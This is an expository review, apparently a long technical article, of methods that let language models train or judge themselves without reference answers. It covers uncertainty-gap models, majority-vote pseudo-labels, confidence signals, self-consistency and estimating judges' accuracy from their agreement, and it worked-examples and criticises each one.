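Suppose the solver starts at 60 nats and the verifier at 40, α is twice β, b/k is 5 nats and r is 0.25 per epoch. The starting gap is 20 nats, so δ is 20 − 5 = 15. Solver uncertainty falls by 2 × 15 = 30 nats, to 30, verifier uncertainty falls by 15 nats, to 25, and the gap approaches 5. After ten epochs the gap is 6.2 nats. Coming within 1 nat of the final gap takes ln(15)/0.25, or about 11 epochs. Sun and colleagues suggest using this calculation to decide how long to train, estimating the constants from the first few epochs.

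In the solution, the gap can stop shrinking before it reaches zero, but this comes from replacing f(G) with its tangent. In the original equation, f(G) is positive for every positive gap, so the gap keeps shrinking towards zero. For example, if f(G) = G² and the starting gap is 20 nats, the tangent is 40G − 400, which reaches zero at a gap of 10 nats. The approximate solution levels off there, while the exact one keeps falling, ever more slowly. A real training run may well level off at a positive gap, but the theory doesn't explain why it would.

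Sun and colleagues also derive that a larger starting gap leads to a lower final solver uncertainty. For each extra nat of starting gap, the final solver uncertainty changes by −β/(α − β) in their main text and by −α/(α − β) in their appendix. The results differ because the main text holds the verifier's starting value fixed, while the appendix holds the solver's fixed. In the example above, starting the verifier at 39 widens the gap by 1 nat and lowers the final solver uncertainty from 30 to 28, as in the appendix. Starting the solver at 61 widens the gap by the same amount but lowers the final value only to 29, as in the main text. The second result is odd because a solver that starts out less certain ends up more certain. In the equations, this happens because the larger gap pushes both uncertainties down further. Both versions also treat b/k as constant, although it comes from a tangent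 drawn at the starting gap and would normally change with it.

### Ten epochs with Phi and Llama models

Sun and colleagues trained three of Microsoft's small Phi models and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. For each problem, a model sampled 16 responses of up to 512 tokens and judged each one, either by labeling it true or false or by giving it a quality score from 0 to 1. It then trained on the selected responses for ten epochs. Both methods used problems from GSM8K and MATH. The true-or-false method also used ProntoQA (logical deductions with true-or-false answers) and MBPP (short programming tasks).

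Accuracy rose considerably for the two models with detailed results. The table shows their accuracy on the training problems, using quality scores, next to the scores the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) gives for the same models.

| Model | Problems | Before training | After self-improvement | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | MATH | 30.3% | 45.1% | 64.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
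| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 75.6% |

The models could not have memorised the answer key, since the training didn't use it. But Phi-4-mini started at less than half its published score on MATH, and its gain on GSM8K only brought it up to the published figure. Some of the improvement may therefore be ability the model already had but that didn't show under random sampling with a 512-token limit. This may not be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.2-3B ended above its published scores. The comparison is also rough, because the prompts and problems differ between the two sources.

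Both uncertainties fell during training, quickly at first and then more slowly. Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to them and report R² values above 0.9 for Phi-4-mini. They also plotted the gap against its rate of change and found a nearly straight line. This adds little evidence, because any quantity that decays exponentially towards a limit produces a straight line in such a plot. The fits used all ten epochs, so they don't test whether the first few epochs can predict the rest.

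Sun and colleagues reply to such doubts that their model is phenomenological. It describes the overall behaviour of training without deriving it from the workings of a neural network, much as thermodynamics describes a gas without following each molecule. They call the constant α and β a local approximation, say that letting them vary would make them almost impossible to estimate, and consider the close fit enough support for the simpler version. This is reasonable for a description of how uncertainty falls.

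They have less support for their claim that the current gap contains all the information needed to predict its next change. They tested whether adding the previous gap improved the prediction, and in 15 of 16 tests it made no significant difference. They write that this "statistically proves" that history adds little, but the reported p-values imply that most of these tests had only about ten data points, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

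The fitted constants vary with a model's earlier training. Sun and colleagues compared three versions of a one-billion-parameter model. The version with the least earlier training had an α of 146, and the version that had already had mathematics training and reinforcement learning had an α of 16. They interpret the lower value as a sign that that version was already close to its limit.

The equations also cover outside data, which in these experiments meant replacing some of the selected responses with ones from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. They predict that the total amount of outside data matters, but not when it is added. Sun and colleagues added it in the first epoch, evenly over all epochs, or in the eighth epoch, and final accuracy differed by 0.5 to 2.2 points between schedules. They call these differences slight, but the 2.2-point difference was for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, where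 the outside data improved accuracy by only 3.4 points on average. On GSM8K, the data hardly helped Phi-4-mini and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 0.8 points.

### Does lower uncertainty mean higher accuracy?

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty and accuracy differ, but offer correlations between them as evidence that uncertainty can replace accuracy. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy rises in exact proportion as solver uncertainty falls.

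| Problems | Judging method | Phi-4-mini | Phi-3.5-mini | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Quality score | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.99 | −0.96 |
| GSM8K | True or false | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| MATH | Quality score | −0.98 | +0.18 | −0.96 | −0.97 |
| MATH | True or false | −0.98 | +0.17 | −0.90 | −0.97 |
| ProntoQA | True or false | −0.85 | −0.76 | −0.90 | −0.87 |
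| MBPP | True or false | −0.67 | −0.94 | −0.95 | −0.87 |

Of the 24 correlations, 20 lie between −0.85 and −0.99. Their meaning depends on which data points were used to compute them, which Sun and colleagues don't state directly. The data points are probably the checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from a single training run, because each coefficient belongs to one model, one set of problems and one judging method. The reported significance levels are consistent with this. The correlation of −0.67 is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, which under the usual test implies between 9 and 13 data points. A run of ten epochs would give 11, one for each epoch plus the starting model.

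If accuracy rises steadily over the checkpoints of one run, any quantity that falls steadily will correlate strongly with it, whether or not the two are connected. The number of epochs left in the run, for example, would have a correlation close to −1 with accuracy. The table therefore shows that uncertainty fell while accuracy rose in most runs. It doesn't show that a less uncertain model is more accurate than another model, or that the likelier of two responses is more often correct.

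Uncertainty was also bound to fall in these runs, because the verifier uncertainty is the training loss. Each update makes the selected responses more likely, so the next samples tend to resemble them and have lower negative log-likelihoods. Solver uncertainty usually falls too, because the model concentrates its probability on fewer responses. All this would happen even if the verifier selected a wrong response to every problem. Sun and colleagues see the match between the measure and the training loss as an advantage, because ordinary supervised training also minimises the negative log-likelihood of correct responses, but this argument works only if the selected responses are correct.

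After several epochs on MATH, the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3-mini began to fall while their uncertainty kept falling. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models were learning from wrong responses with low uncertainty, as in the four-response example, and leave a solution to future work. The correlation between uncertainty and accuracy for Phi-3.5-mini, about +0.17, reflects this decline. The correlations for Phi-3-mini are −0.96 and −0.90, so the correlation over a whole run can be strongly negative even when accuracy and uncertainty fall together towards the end.

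The exponential curves fitted closely for all four models, including the two whose accuracy fell. Neither the uncertainty nor the quality of the fit revealed the drop, so nobody would have noticed it without reference answers.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), which Sun and colleagues base their method on, reports a better result for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH. Training the model on the most likely of 50 responses to each problem raised its accuracy by 19% relative to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The set-ups differ in several ways. In particular, the 2024 results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they would not show a later decline like the one Sun and colleagues saw. Picking out the most accurate checkpoint also requires an answer key.

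Verifier accuracy can decline too. When Llama-3.2-3B trained on GSM8K, the accuracy of its selected responses fell, and after eight epochs it was below that of single samples. Sun and colleagues suspect that the per-token rule favours long responses, which are more likely to repeat themselves. Repetition is easy to predict, so it lowers the average uncertainty per token without adding anything to the solution.

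Comparisons between models are even less certain. Sun and colleagues argue that the Phi family's lower starting uncertainty leads to a "better final capability" than the Llama family's. But in their results, Llama-3.2-3B's final accuracy was higher than Phi-4-mini's on MATH (49.2% to 45.1%) and level with it on GSM8K. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) describes a similar problem with perplexity, a standard measure based on the average negative log-likelihood per token of a given text. Perplexity depends on both confidence and correctness, so a less accurate model can get a better score if its confidence matches its accuracy more closely. Solver uncertainty is even less directly related to correctness, because it uses the model's own responses instead of a text known to be right.

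In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), models became steadily more overconfident over repeated rounds of self-training, while their accuracy and the AUROC of their confidence stayed close to where they started. By Sun and colleagues' definition, such a model would have become a more capable solver. But self-training doesn't have to increase confidence. In the same paper, when a model trained once on each of its own unselected samples, its entropy stayed flat for five rounds. This suggests that uncertainty fell in Sun and colleagues' runs mainly because the rule selected likely responses and the model trained on them repeatedly.

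### Choosing among responses to the same problem

Likelihood works as a verifier only if the likelier responses to a problem are correct more often. Sun and colleagues found that selected responses were more accurate than single samples for every untrained model on GSM8K and MATH, though using more than 16 samples added little. This accuracy gain is better evidence than the uncertainty gap, but measuring it requires reference answers. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model's judgements and how much from its likelihoods.

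Choosing a model's likeliest response can improve accuracy without the model judging any responses. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* sampled up to 50 responses to each problem and selected the likeliest. For every combination of model and task tested, this was more accurate than a single random sample. Compared with greedy decoding, the results were mixed. More samples sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model was poor at the task or because total likelihood favoured short responses that left out necessary reasoning. Dividing by length generally gave larger improvements. So when Sun and colleagues' verifier outperforms their solver, the model may not have recognised any mistakes.

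Zenn and Geiping (2026) examined likelihood more closely in *When are likely answers right?*, using Qwen and Olmo models on six sets of problems. When they pooled responses to different problems, the likelier ones were usually correct more often, especially in mathematics. The main exception was an instruction-following test, where base models gave higher probabilities to wrong responses. Using total or per-token likelihood made little difference to the ranking.

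The pattern mostly disappeared when Zenn and Geiping compared 32 responses to the same problem. Likelihood and correctness were positively correlated on some problems and negatively correlated on about as many. The average correlation was close to zero except on MATH-500, where it was positive. As with a pooled AUROC, likelihood can reflect which problems are easy without helping to choose among responses to the same problem.

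Differences in sampling may explain why this result seems to contradict the consistent benefit over single samples. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* used the model's original probabilities, as did Sun and colleagues. Sampling this way occasionally draws a very unlikely token that spoils the rest of the solution, and selecting by likelihood would discard such responses. Zenn and Geiping compared responses sampled at a low temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, so selecting by likelihood would filter out fewer of these mistakes. Neither study tests this explanation directly, but it would also account for the mixed results against greedy decoding, which avoids unlikely tokens altogether.

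Zenn and Geiping also found that likelihood was more informative on problems that a model answered correctly more often. It is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where a verifier is most needed. They conclude that self-improvement based on likelihood may require a model that is already fairly accurate. When they trained models on likely responses, accuracy often improved on MATH-500, but results elsewhere were mixed. Sun and colleagues' main experiments were in mathematics, where likelihood works best, so those experiments give little reason to expect similar results on the open-ended tasks that uncertainty is supposed to make measurable.

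Likelihood didn't improve majority voting much either. Zenn and Geiping compared the unweighted vote with one that gives likelier responses more weight. With ordinary low-temperature samples, the weighted vote was often less accurate.

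## How can agreement or confidence stand in for correctness?

Likelihood is one of several signals that researchers compute from a model's own outputs and use in place of correctness. He and colleagues divide the signals used as training rewards into two families. Agreement signals compare several responses to the same problem, on the assumption that recurring answers are more often correct. Confidence signals use the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, on the assumption that a model is more often right when it is more certain. Researchers can get a third kind of signal by asking the model whether its answer is correct.

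### Counting matching answers

When the majority vote is used as the reward, as in Zuo and colleagues' method, each response with the most common answer scores 1 and the rest score 0. Researchers call that answer a pseudo-label because training treats it as correct. The agreement rate is the average of these rewards over a group of responses. The agreement rates for the four-problem example are as follows.

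| Problem | Solver accuracy | Agreement rate | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.575 | 0.50 |

The agreement rate measures how often the solver gives its most common answer to a problem. If each problem has a single correct answer, the agreement rate is an upper limit on the accuracy of the same responses, because the correct answer can't be more common than the most common one. The two are equal when the vote is right, so the difference of 0.175 comes entirely from C and D. The limit is often loose, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a problem has an agreement rate of 1 and an accuracy of 0 on it.

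The vote acts as a verifier without checking the reasoning, so its accuracy depends only on the solver's answers and how many there are.

More samples help only if the correct answer is already the most common one. Suppose the shares in the example are the true probabilities of each answer. On B, the chance that the vote returns the correct answer is 50% with one sample, about 76% with ten and about 99% with 100. On C, it falls from 30% to about 15% and then to less than 0.1%. Taking more samples reduces random error but doesn't correct a model's systematic mistakes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions on which the majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty.

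High agreement is some evidence that a majority answer is correct. In *MILES* (2026), which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, majority answers to high-agreement questions were more accurate than majority answers overall on every benchmark tested. This is a pattern across many questions, and individual pairs such as B and C can be exceptions.

A weak majority can have a surprisingly strong effect on training. Many methods subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward and divide the result by the group's standard deviation. With an agreement rate of f, a response that matches the vote then gets a normalized reward of √((1 − f)/f). This is 0.5 on A but 1.22 on D, so each response with D's wrong answer is reinforced more than twice as strongly as each correct response on A. To address this, *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives positive reward only when the leading answer has a large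 share of the votes and a clear lead over the others.

### Measuring what the vote adds

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) applies the generation-verification gap to any rule that selects one of several responses. The gap is the accuracy of the selected response minus the solver's accuracy. In the example, selecting by vote gives a gap of 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, which is the average of gains of 0.2 on A and 0.5 on B, a loss of 0.3 on C, and no change on D.

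Shafayat and colleagues found a positive gap on three sets of test problems, using 32 responses to each problem. They expect the vote to be a useful training signal as long as the gap stays positive. However, checking this condition requires the correct answers, because both accuracies depend on them.

Using the majority answer in place of the correct one doesn't solve the problem, because the vote would then be right by definition and the solver's measured accuracy would be how often it agrees with the vote. In the example, the calculated gap between the vote's accuracy and the solver's would be 1 − 0.575 = 0.425, over four times the true figure. The gap would be largest on D, where voting can't help.

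### Matching answers that look different

Voting also needs a program to extract the final answer from each response and recognise when two answers are the same. This is fairly easy in mathematics, but He and colleagues point out that many general tasks have no suitable rule for comparing answers.

Mistakes in matching answers can change the result of a vote. If two of B's five correct responses give the answer as 1/2, two as 0.5 and one as 50%, a program that compares the text will count three different answers, and the wrong answer shared by three responses will win. Unreadable answers can also distort the agreement rate. Shafayat and colleagues take the vote only among responses from which their program can extract an answer. If D's six scattered responses had no readable answer, excluding them would raise its agreement rate from 0.4 to 1.

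Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, group answers by meaning instead. Their method, EMPO, puts two responses in the same group if each implies the other. For mathematics, it uses text-matching rules, and for answers written as sentences, a small language model decides. A response's reward is the share of all responses that belong to its group:

reward(y) = size of y's group / number of responses

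On C, the six matching wrong responses get 0.6 each, the three correct ones 0.3 and the remaining one 0.1. The average is 0.46, so training still discourages the correct responses. But this reward can encourage correct responses even when they are outvoted. If four responses share a wrong answer, three are correct and three each give a different wrong answer, the average is 0.28. The correct responses score 0.3, so training slightly encourages them, whereas a vote would give them zero.

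Zhang and colleagues also calculate the semantic entropy of the whole group. If p_j is the share of responses in meaning group j, it is

H = −Σ p_j log p_j

Like the agreement rate, semantic entropy describes the solver, but it accounts for every answer, not only the most common one. It is zero when all responses mean the same thing. With natural logarithms, it is 1.17 for B, 0.90 for C and 1.75 for D. D is clearly the least certain, but C still looks more reliable than B.

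EMPO trains only on questions whose entropy lies between two thresholds. Zhang and colleagues exclude questions with very high entropy because they regard the answers as unreliable, and those with very low entropy because further training on them would add little and might make the model overconfident. Grouping answers by meaning lets them train on free-form questions in subjects such as physics and economics. These questions still have right answers, though, so grouping by meaning doesn't make agreement a measure of quality for creative writing.

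### Asking the same question in other words

If a mistake comes from the wording of a question, changing the wording may expose it. Several methods therefore compare a model's answers to a question with its answers to rephrased versions. They assume that rephrasing doesn't change the correct answer and that the model is less likely to repeat a mistake than a correct answer.

The methods combine answers to the original and rephrased questions differently. In He and colleagues' formula for Co-rewarding, a response earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to the rephrased one. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a single vote over a mixture of answers to all the versions. Self-Harmony, which Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning What to Practice*, selects the answer with the highest harmonic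 mean of its shares on the two questions, 2pq/(p + q), where p is its share on the original and q its share on the rephrased one.

These rules can give different results for the same responses. Suppose that, of ten responses to a rephrased version of C, four are correct, two give the old wrong answer, and four are scattered among other answers.

| Rule | Correct answer | Shared wrong answer | Result |
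|---|---|---|---|
| Co-rewarding (points) | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Joint vote (responses out of 20) | 7 | 8 | Wrong answer |
| Self-Harmony (harmonic mean) | 0.34 | 0.30 | Correct answer |

The harmonic mean works here because it penalises an answer that is common under one wording but rare under the other. If the model had made the same mistake under both wordings, all three rules would have favoured the wrong answer, which is why rephrasing can't correct a fact the model has learned wrongly.

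The versions may not be independent either. Bai and colleagues have the model write them, giving it its own majority answer in the prompt and telling it to keep that answer. If the majority answer is wrong, the model might alter the question to fit it. The cross-version vote then measures how consistently the model answers a set of questions, some of which may no longer have the same correct answer as the original.

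### Confidence in each token

Confidence signals need only one response because they don't compare answers. They can be calculated for any kind of task, but they require access to the model's probabilities. At each position in a response, the model assigns a probability π(v) to every token v in a vocabulary of V tokens. Four signals measure how confident the model's choice of token looks, and higher values mean more confidence. The last two columns of the table show their values for a vocabulary of four tokens, assuming the model samples the most likely token.

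| Signal | Value at one position | Probabilities 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | Probabilities 0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | log π(drawn token) | −0.36 | −0.69 |
| Probability disparity | highest π(v) − second-highest π(v) | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Negative token entropy | Σ π(v) log π(v) | −0.94 | −0.79 |
| Self-certainty | −log V − (1/V) Σ log π(v) | 0.43 | 1.27 |

The sequence probability is the chance that the model produces that exact response, calculated by adding up the token log-probabilities and taking the exponential. The other signals are usually averages over token positions. Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely.

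These signals can rank two cases in opposite orders, although He et al. treat them as different ways of rewarding the same thing. In the table, log-probability and disparity indicate more confidence in the first case, while entropy and self-certainty indicate more in the second, where two tokens have almost equal probability and the others have almost none.

All four measures describe the solver, and they become part of a verifier when researchers use them to choose between responses. Sun and colleagues compute their solver and verifier uncertainties this way from log-probabilities. The assumption is that certainty about tokens reflects certainty about the answer, but it doesn't always. A model may split its probability between "so" and "therefore" while giving the number that follows a probability near one. It may also make a mistake early on and then give the resulting answer a high probability,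 because that answer follows from what it has already written. One method measures disparity only on the tokens of the final answer, which avoids the first problem but not the second.

### The model's verdict on its own answer

Asking a model whether its response is correct gives a signal about the verifier. This assumes that the model is more likely to accept correct responses than wrong ones.

The share of responses the model accepts isn't an estimate of its accuracy. The verifier in the earlier example accepts 80% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 40% of the time, the verifier accepts 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.5, or 50% of all responses. A verifier that accepts half of all responses at random would accept the same share. To tell the two verifiers apart, researchers need to know which responses are correct or have some other source of information.

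When there are no reference answers, one possible sign of whether a model is correct is whether it contradicts itself. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, mention that ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, then answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They define generator-validator consistency as how often a model's verdict on its own output agrees with what it was asked to produce.

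Counting how often a model approves its own answers would give a perfect score to a model that always says "correct". Li and colleagues therefore ask the model at random for either a correct or a deliberately incorrect answer. The model is consistent if it accepts answers meant to be correct and rejects those meant to be incorrect. For other tasks, they ask it to choose between its answer and an alternative, shown in random order. Guessing gives 50% in either case. In tests from June 2023, GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time overall, 95% on factual questions but only 62% on puzzles that required changing one number in an equation.

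Consistency describes both roles together and can't separate them. Suppose the solver produces the kind of answer requested with probability s, the verifier judges correctly with probability v, and their errors are independent. Consistency is then

sv + (1 − s)(1 − v)

The second term counts cases where both are wrong. If one role is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, consistency is 0.66, whichever role is better.

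A single model's errors are unlikely to be independent. One of the factual questions is about Bruce Willis's real first name, which is Walter. A model that has wrongly learned that the name is John will give John as the correct answer, choose John when asked to judge, and count as consistent. On factual questions, consistent answers were right only 10 percentage points more often than inconsistent ones.

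Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B, an open model, on its own consistent pairs of answers and verdicts. Over three rounds, average consistency rose from 65% to 94%, and solving and judging also improved on most tasks. But on the equation puzzles, the solver's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.5% between the second and third rounds, while consistency stayed at 97%.

### Agreement as a measure of difficulty

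Some systems write their own problems, so they need to estimate difficulty as well as correctness. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train two copies of a model. One, the challenger, writes mathematics problems, and the other is the solver. The solver answers each new problem ten times, and the challenger receives a reward based on the agreement rate p:

reward = 1 − 2|p − ½|

The reward is highest when half the answers agree and zero when all of them do. A separate penalty discourages repetitive problems. A target of one half makes sense if p is the solver's accuracy, because a 0/1 reward varies most within a group when half the responses receive it. Huang, Yu and colleagues call p the solver's "empirical accuracy", and Bai and colleagues also call the agreement rate "accuracy" in their difficulty filter. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) describes the R-Zero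 reward more precisely, as measuring only how confused the solver is.

In the four-problem example, the rewards are 0.4 for A, 1 for B and 0.8 for both C and D. C and D look equally difficult, although the solver is right 30% of the time on C and never on D. R-Zero then trains the solver on problems where between three and seven of the ten answers match. This filter discards A and keeps B, C and D, but two of those three pseudo-labels are wrong.

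R-Zero's actual pseudo-labels were better than this, but they got worse each round. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, 79% were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The first-round solver's accuracy on each round's problems also fell, from 59% to 53% and then 47%. Huang, Yu and colleagues conclude that the challenger was writing harder problems. It may also have been writing more faulty ones, which this comparison would not reveal because it treats GPT-4o's answer as correct even if a problem has no correct answer.

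Agreement can't show whether a solver's answers differ because it made mistakes or because the question is ambiguous. If the question is "What is the size of a square with sides of 5?", a solver that calculates the area half the time and the perimeter the other half will answer 25 and 20 equally often. Its agreement rate is 50%, which earns the challenger the full reward even though every calculation is correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues suggest that very low agreement often indicates an ambiguous or badly posed question, and that their filter therefore improves quality. Removing the filter lowered the average score on general reasoning tests from 31.2% to 26.7%, but the filter excludes easy problems as well as doubtful ones, so the experiment doesn't show which exclusion helped. A question with two equally common readings still passes the filter, because its agreement rate is in the middle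 of the accepted range.

Wei and colleagues add a second condition in their system, DiagEvo. The agreement rate must be between 25% and 75%, and the most common answer must have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. The second condition excludes the question about the square, where the ratio is 1. It can also exclude a sound but hard problem on which a correct and a wrong answer are almost equally common.

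However, an answer can have a clear lead and still be wrong. In the four-problem example, the ratio is 1.67 for B, 2 for C and 4 for D, so all three pass, even though none of the responses to D are correct. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors can pass their filter. They measured its effect on 200 problems with human-checked answers. After five rounds of training, 75% of the pseudo-labels were correct with the second condition and 72% without it, a difference of only six problems.

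DiagEvo also uses agreement to decide when the solver has overcome a weakness. It keeps a list of recurring causes of error and marks one as "Mastered" when average agreement on problems targeting it reaches 70%. One cause was failing to check solutions against the original equation. Asked for the sum of the solutions to √(x + 6) = x, the solver at first accepted both 3 and −2 and answered 1. After more training, it rejected −2 and correctly answered 3, and agreement on this type of problem rose from 48% to 75%. If the solver had learned to skip the check every time, agreement could have risen just as much, and DiagEvo would still have marked the weakness as mastered.

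## Can accuracy be estimated from how several judges agree?

Agreement among one model's samples can't reveal a mistake they all share, but another model that doesn't make that mistake will disagree with them. Statisticians can estimate error rates from such disagreements if several judges assess the same cases and tend to make mistakes on different ones. A judge can be a verifier, a person, or a solver whose answers we compare with other solvers' answers.

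### Error rates without the truth

An early method comes from medical statistics, where patient records contain measurement errors. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a model that estimates each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true response.

We could count each judge's errors if we knew the true answers, and work out the most probable answers if we knew the error rates. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates both. It starts from a guess at the true answers, often the majority vote, and estimates how often each judge departs from it. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable judges, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

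Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that although each round fits the observed answers better than the last, the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than those close to it but not the best overall. If the majority vote is a poor starting point, the final estimates may be poor too.

### Three judges and three agreement rates

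Platanios, Blum and Mitchell's *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* shows that three judges are enough to solve for accuracy exactly when verdicts are yes/no. Suppose three verifiers label each response "correct" or "wrong", and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. Suppose also that their errors are symmetric, meaning each verifier is right equally often on correct and on wrong responses.

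Two verifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

We can call 2p − 1 a judge's margin over guessing. It is 0 for a judge who flips a coin and 1 for a judge who is always right. Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown margins.

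| Pair | Agreement | Product of the two margins |
|---|---|---|
| Judges 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| Judges 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| Judges 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of judge 1's margin, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Judge 1's margin is therefore 0.8, and its accuracy is 90%. Judge 2's margin is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, and judge 3's is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, so their accuracies are 80% and 70%.

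However, 0.64 has a second square root, −0.8. With that root, the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%, and the agreement rates are the same, because reversing every judge's answers doesn't change how often the judges agree. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell exclude this second solution by assuming that the judges beat chance. In the example, it would be enough to know that one judge does, since the positive products mean that all three margins have the same sign. Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most judges beat chance.

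The calculation also needs a lot of data if one judge is weak. If judge 3 were right only 55% of the time, its agreement with judge 2 would be 53%. Measuring that rate as 54% would lower the estimate for judge 1 from 90% to 85%. Errors of this size would be common even with 2,500 responses, because an agreement rate near 50% would then have a standard error of one percentage point.

### Verdicts that lean towards "correct"

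Language-model verifiers rarely have symmetric errors, because they tend to accept too many answers. In the extreme case, three verifiers that accept everything always agree, so the formula gives each an estimated accuracy of 100%.

Parisi and colleagues avoid this by using covariance, which measures whether two judges' verdicts vary together from case to case. A judge who always gives the same verdict has a covariance of zero with everyone else. If "correct" counts as +1 and "wrong" as −1, then

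covariance of judges i and j = (2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − b²)

Here π is a judge's balanced accuracy, and b is the share of correct responses minus the share of wrong ones. The factor 1 − b² is the same for every pair of judges, so the covariances are enough to rank them, but calculating their accuracies also requires b. When the judges assess a solver's responses, b depends only on the solver's accuracy. In the four-problem example, 40% of the responses are correct, so b is −0.2 and the factor is 0.96.

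*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) estimates judges' accuracies by measuring how the verdicts of three judges vary together, as well as how each pair's verdicts do. The seven unknowns are the solver's accuracy and, for each judge, one acceptance rate for correct responses and one for wrong ones. The judges' overall acceptance rates and the covariances of the three pairs supply six numbers, and the three-way measurement supplies the seventh.

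In principle, three verifiers are enough to recover both the solver's accuracy and their own without an answer key, except that a mirror-image solution, with correct and incorrect swapped, fits equally well. This would solve much of the measurement problem if the verifiers' errors were independent.

### What happens when judges share mistakes

Suppose two of the three judges are copies of one model that is right 70% of the time, and the third is an independent judge with the same accuracy. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third judge 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The symmetric formula estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and the independent judge's at 58%. It treats the copies' perfect agreement as evidence that they are never wrong, so it attributes every disagreement to an error by the third judge.

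Three agreement rates can't reveal this mistake, because three unknown accuracies can be chosen to fit them exactly. A fourth judge adds three more agreement rates but only one more unknown, so independence can be checked. If all four judges are independent, the product of margins for judges 1 and 2 times that for judges 3 and 4 must equal the product for 1 and 3 times that for 2 and 4. If judges 1 and 2 are copies and all four judges are 70% accurate, the two results are 0.16 and 0.026, and this mismatch shows that the judges aren't all independent.

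Parisi and colleagues generalise this check to a "cartel", a group of judges who all aim at the same target instead of the truth. A cartel leaves a recognisable pattern in the covariances between judges. Parisi and colleagues also use these covariances to weight the judges' votes. A small cartel distorts the weighted vote less than it distorts a simple majority vote, even when its members are unknown.

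A cartel that includes every judge leaves no such pattern. For example, three judges might all follow a popular belief that is right in 60% of cases. They follow it 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and depart from it independently of each other. Their agreement rates are again 74%, 66% and 62%, so the formula again gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, but their true accuracies are 58%, 56% and 54%. The formula has measured how often each judge follows the belief, and adding more judges of the same kind would not change the result.

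Differences in difficulty can make judges' errors dependent even if the judges share no false belief. If every judge is right on the easy half of the problems and guesses on the hard half, each has an accuracy of 75%. Two judges then agree on all the easy problems and half of the hard ones, which is also 75% of the total, and from this agreement the formula estimates an accuracy of 85%.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell also propose a method for dependent errors. If e₁ and e₂ are two judges' error rates and e₁₂ is how often both are wrong on the same case, then

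agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

With the joint error rates included, there are always more unknowns than equations. The method chooses the solution in which errors are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow. On two real data sets, its estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. One example is a system that learns to classify noun phrases. One classifier uses spelling (a name ending in "burgh" is probably a city), and another uses surrounding words such as "mayor of". There is some reason to expect classifiers that use such different evidence to make different mistakes. The method would not help with the two copies and one independent judge, because a solution with independent errors already fits those agreement rates exactly.

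Contradictions can supply information that agreement doesn't. A later paper with the same main title, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017), adds logical constraints between categories. For example, nothing can be both a fruit and a vehicle, so if one classifier labels a phrase as a fruit and another labels it as a vehicle, at least one is wrong. This method's estimates also came within a few percent of the true accuracies on four data sets. Mathematics problems with a single answer allow a similar check, since a verifier that accepts two different final answers to one problem has made at least one mistake.

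### How similar are language models' mistakes?

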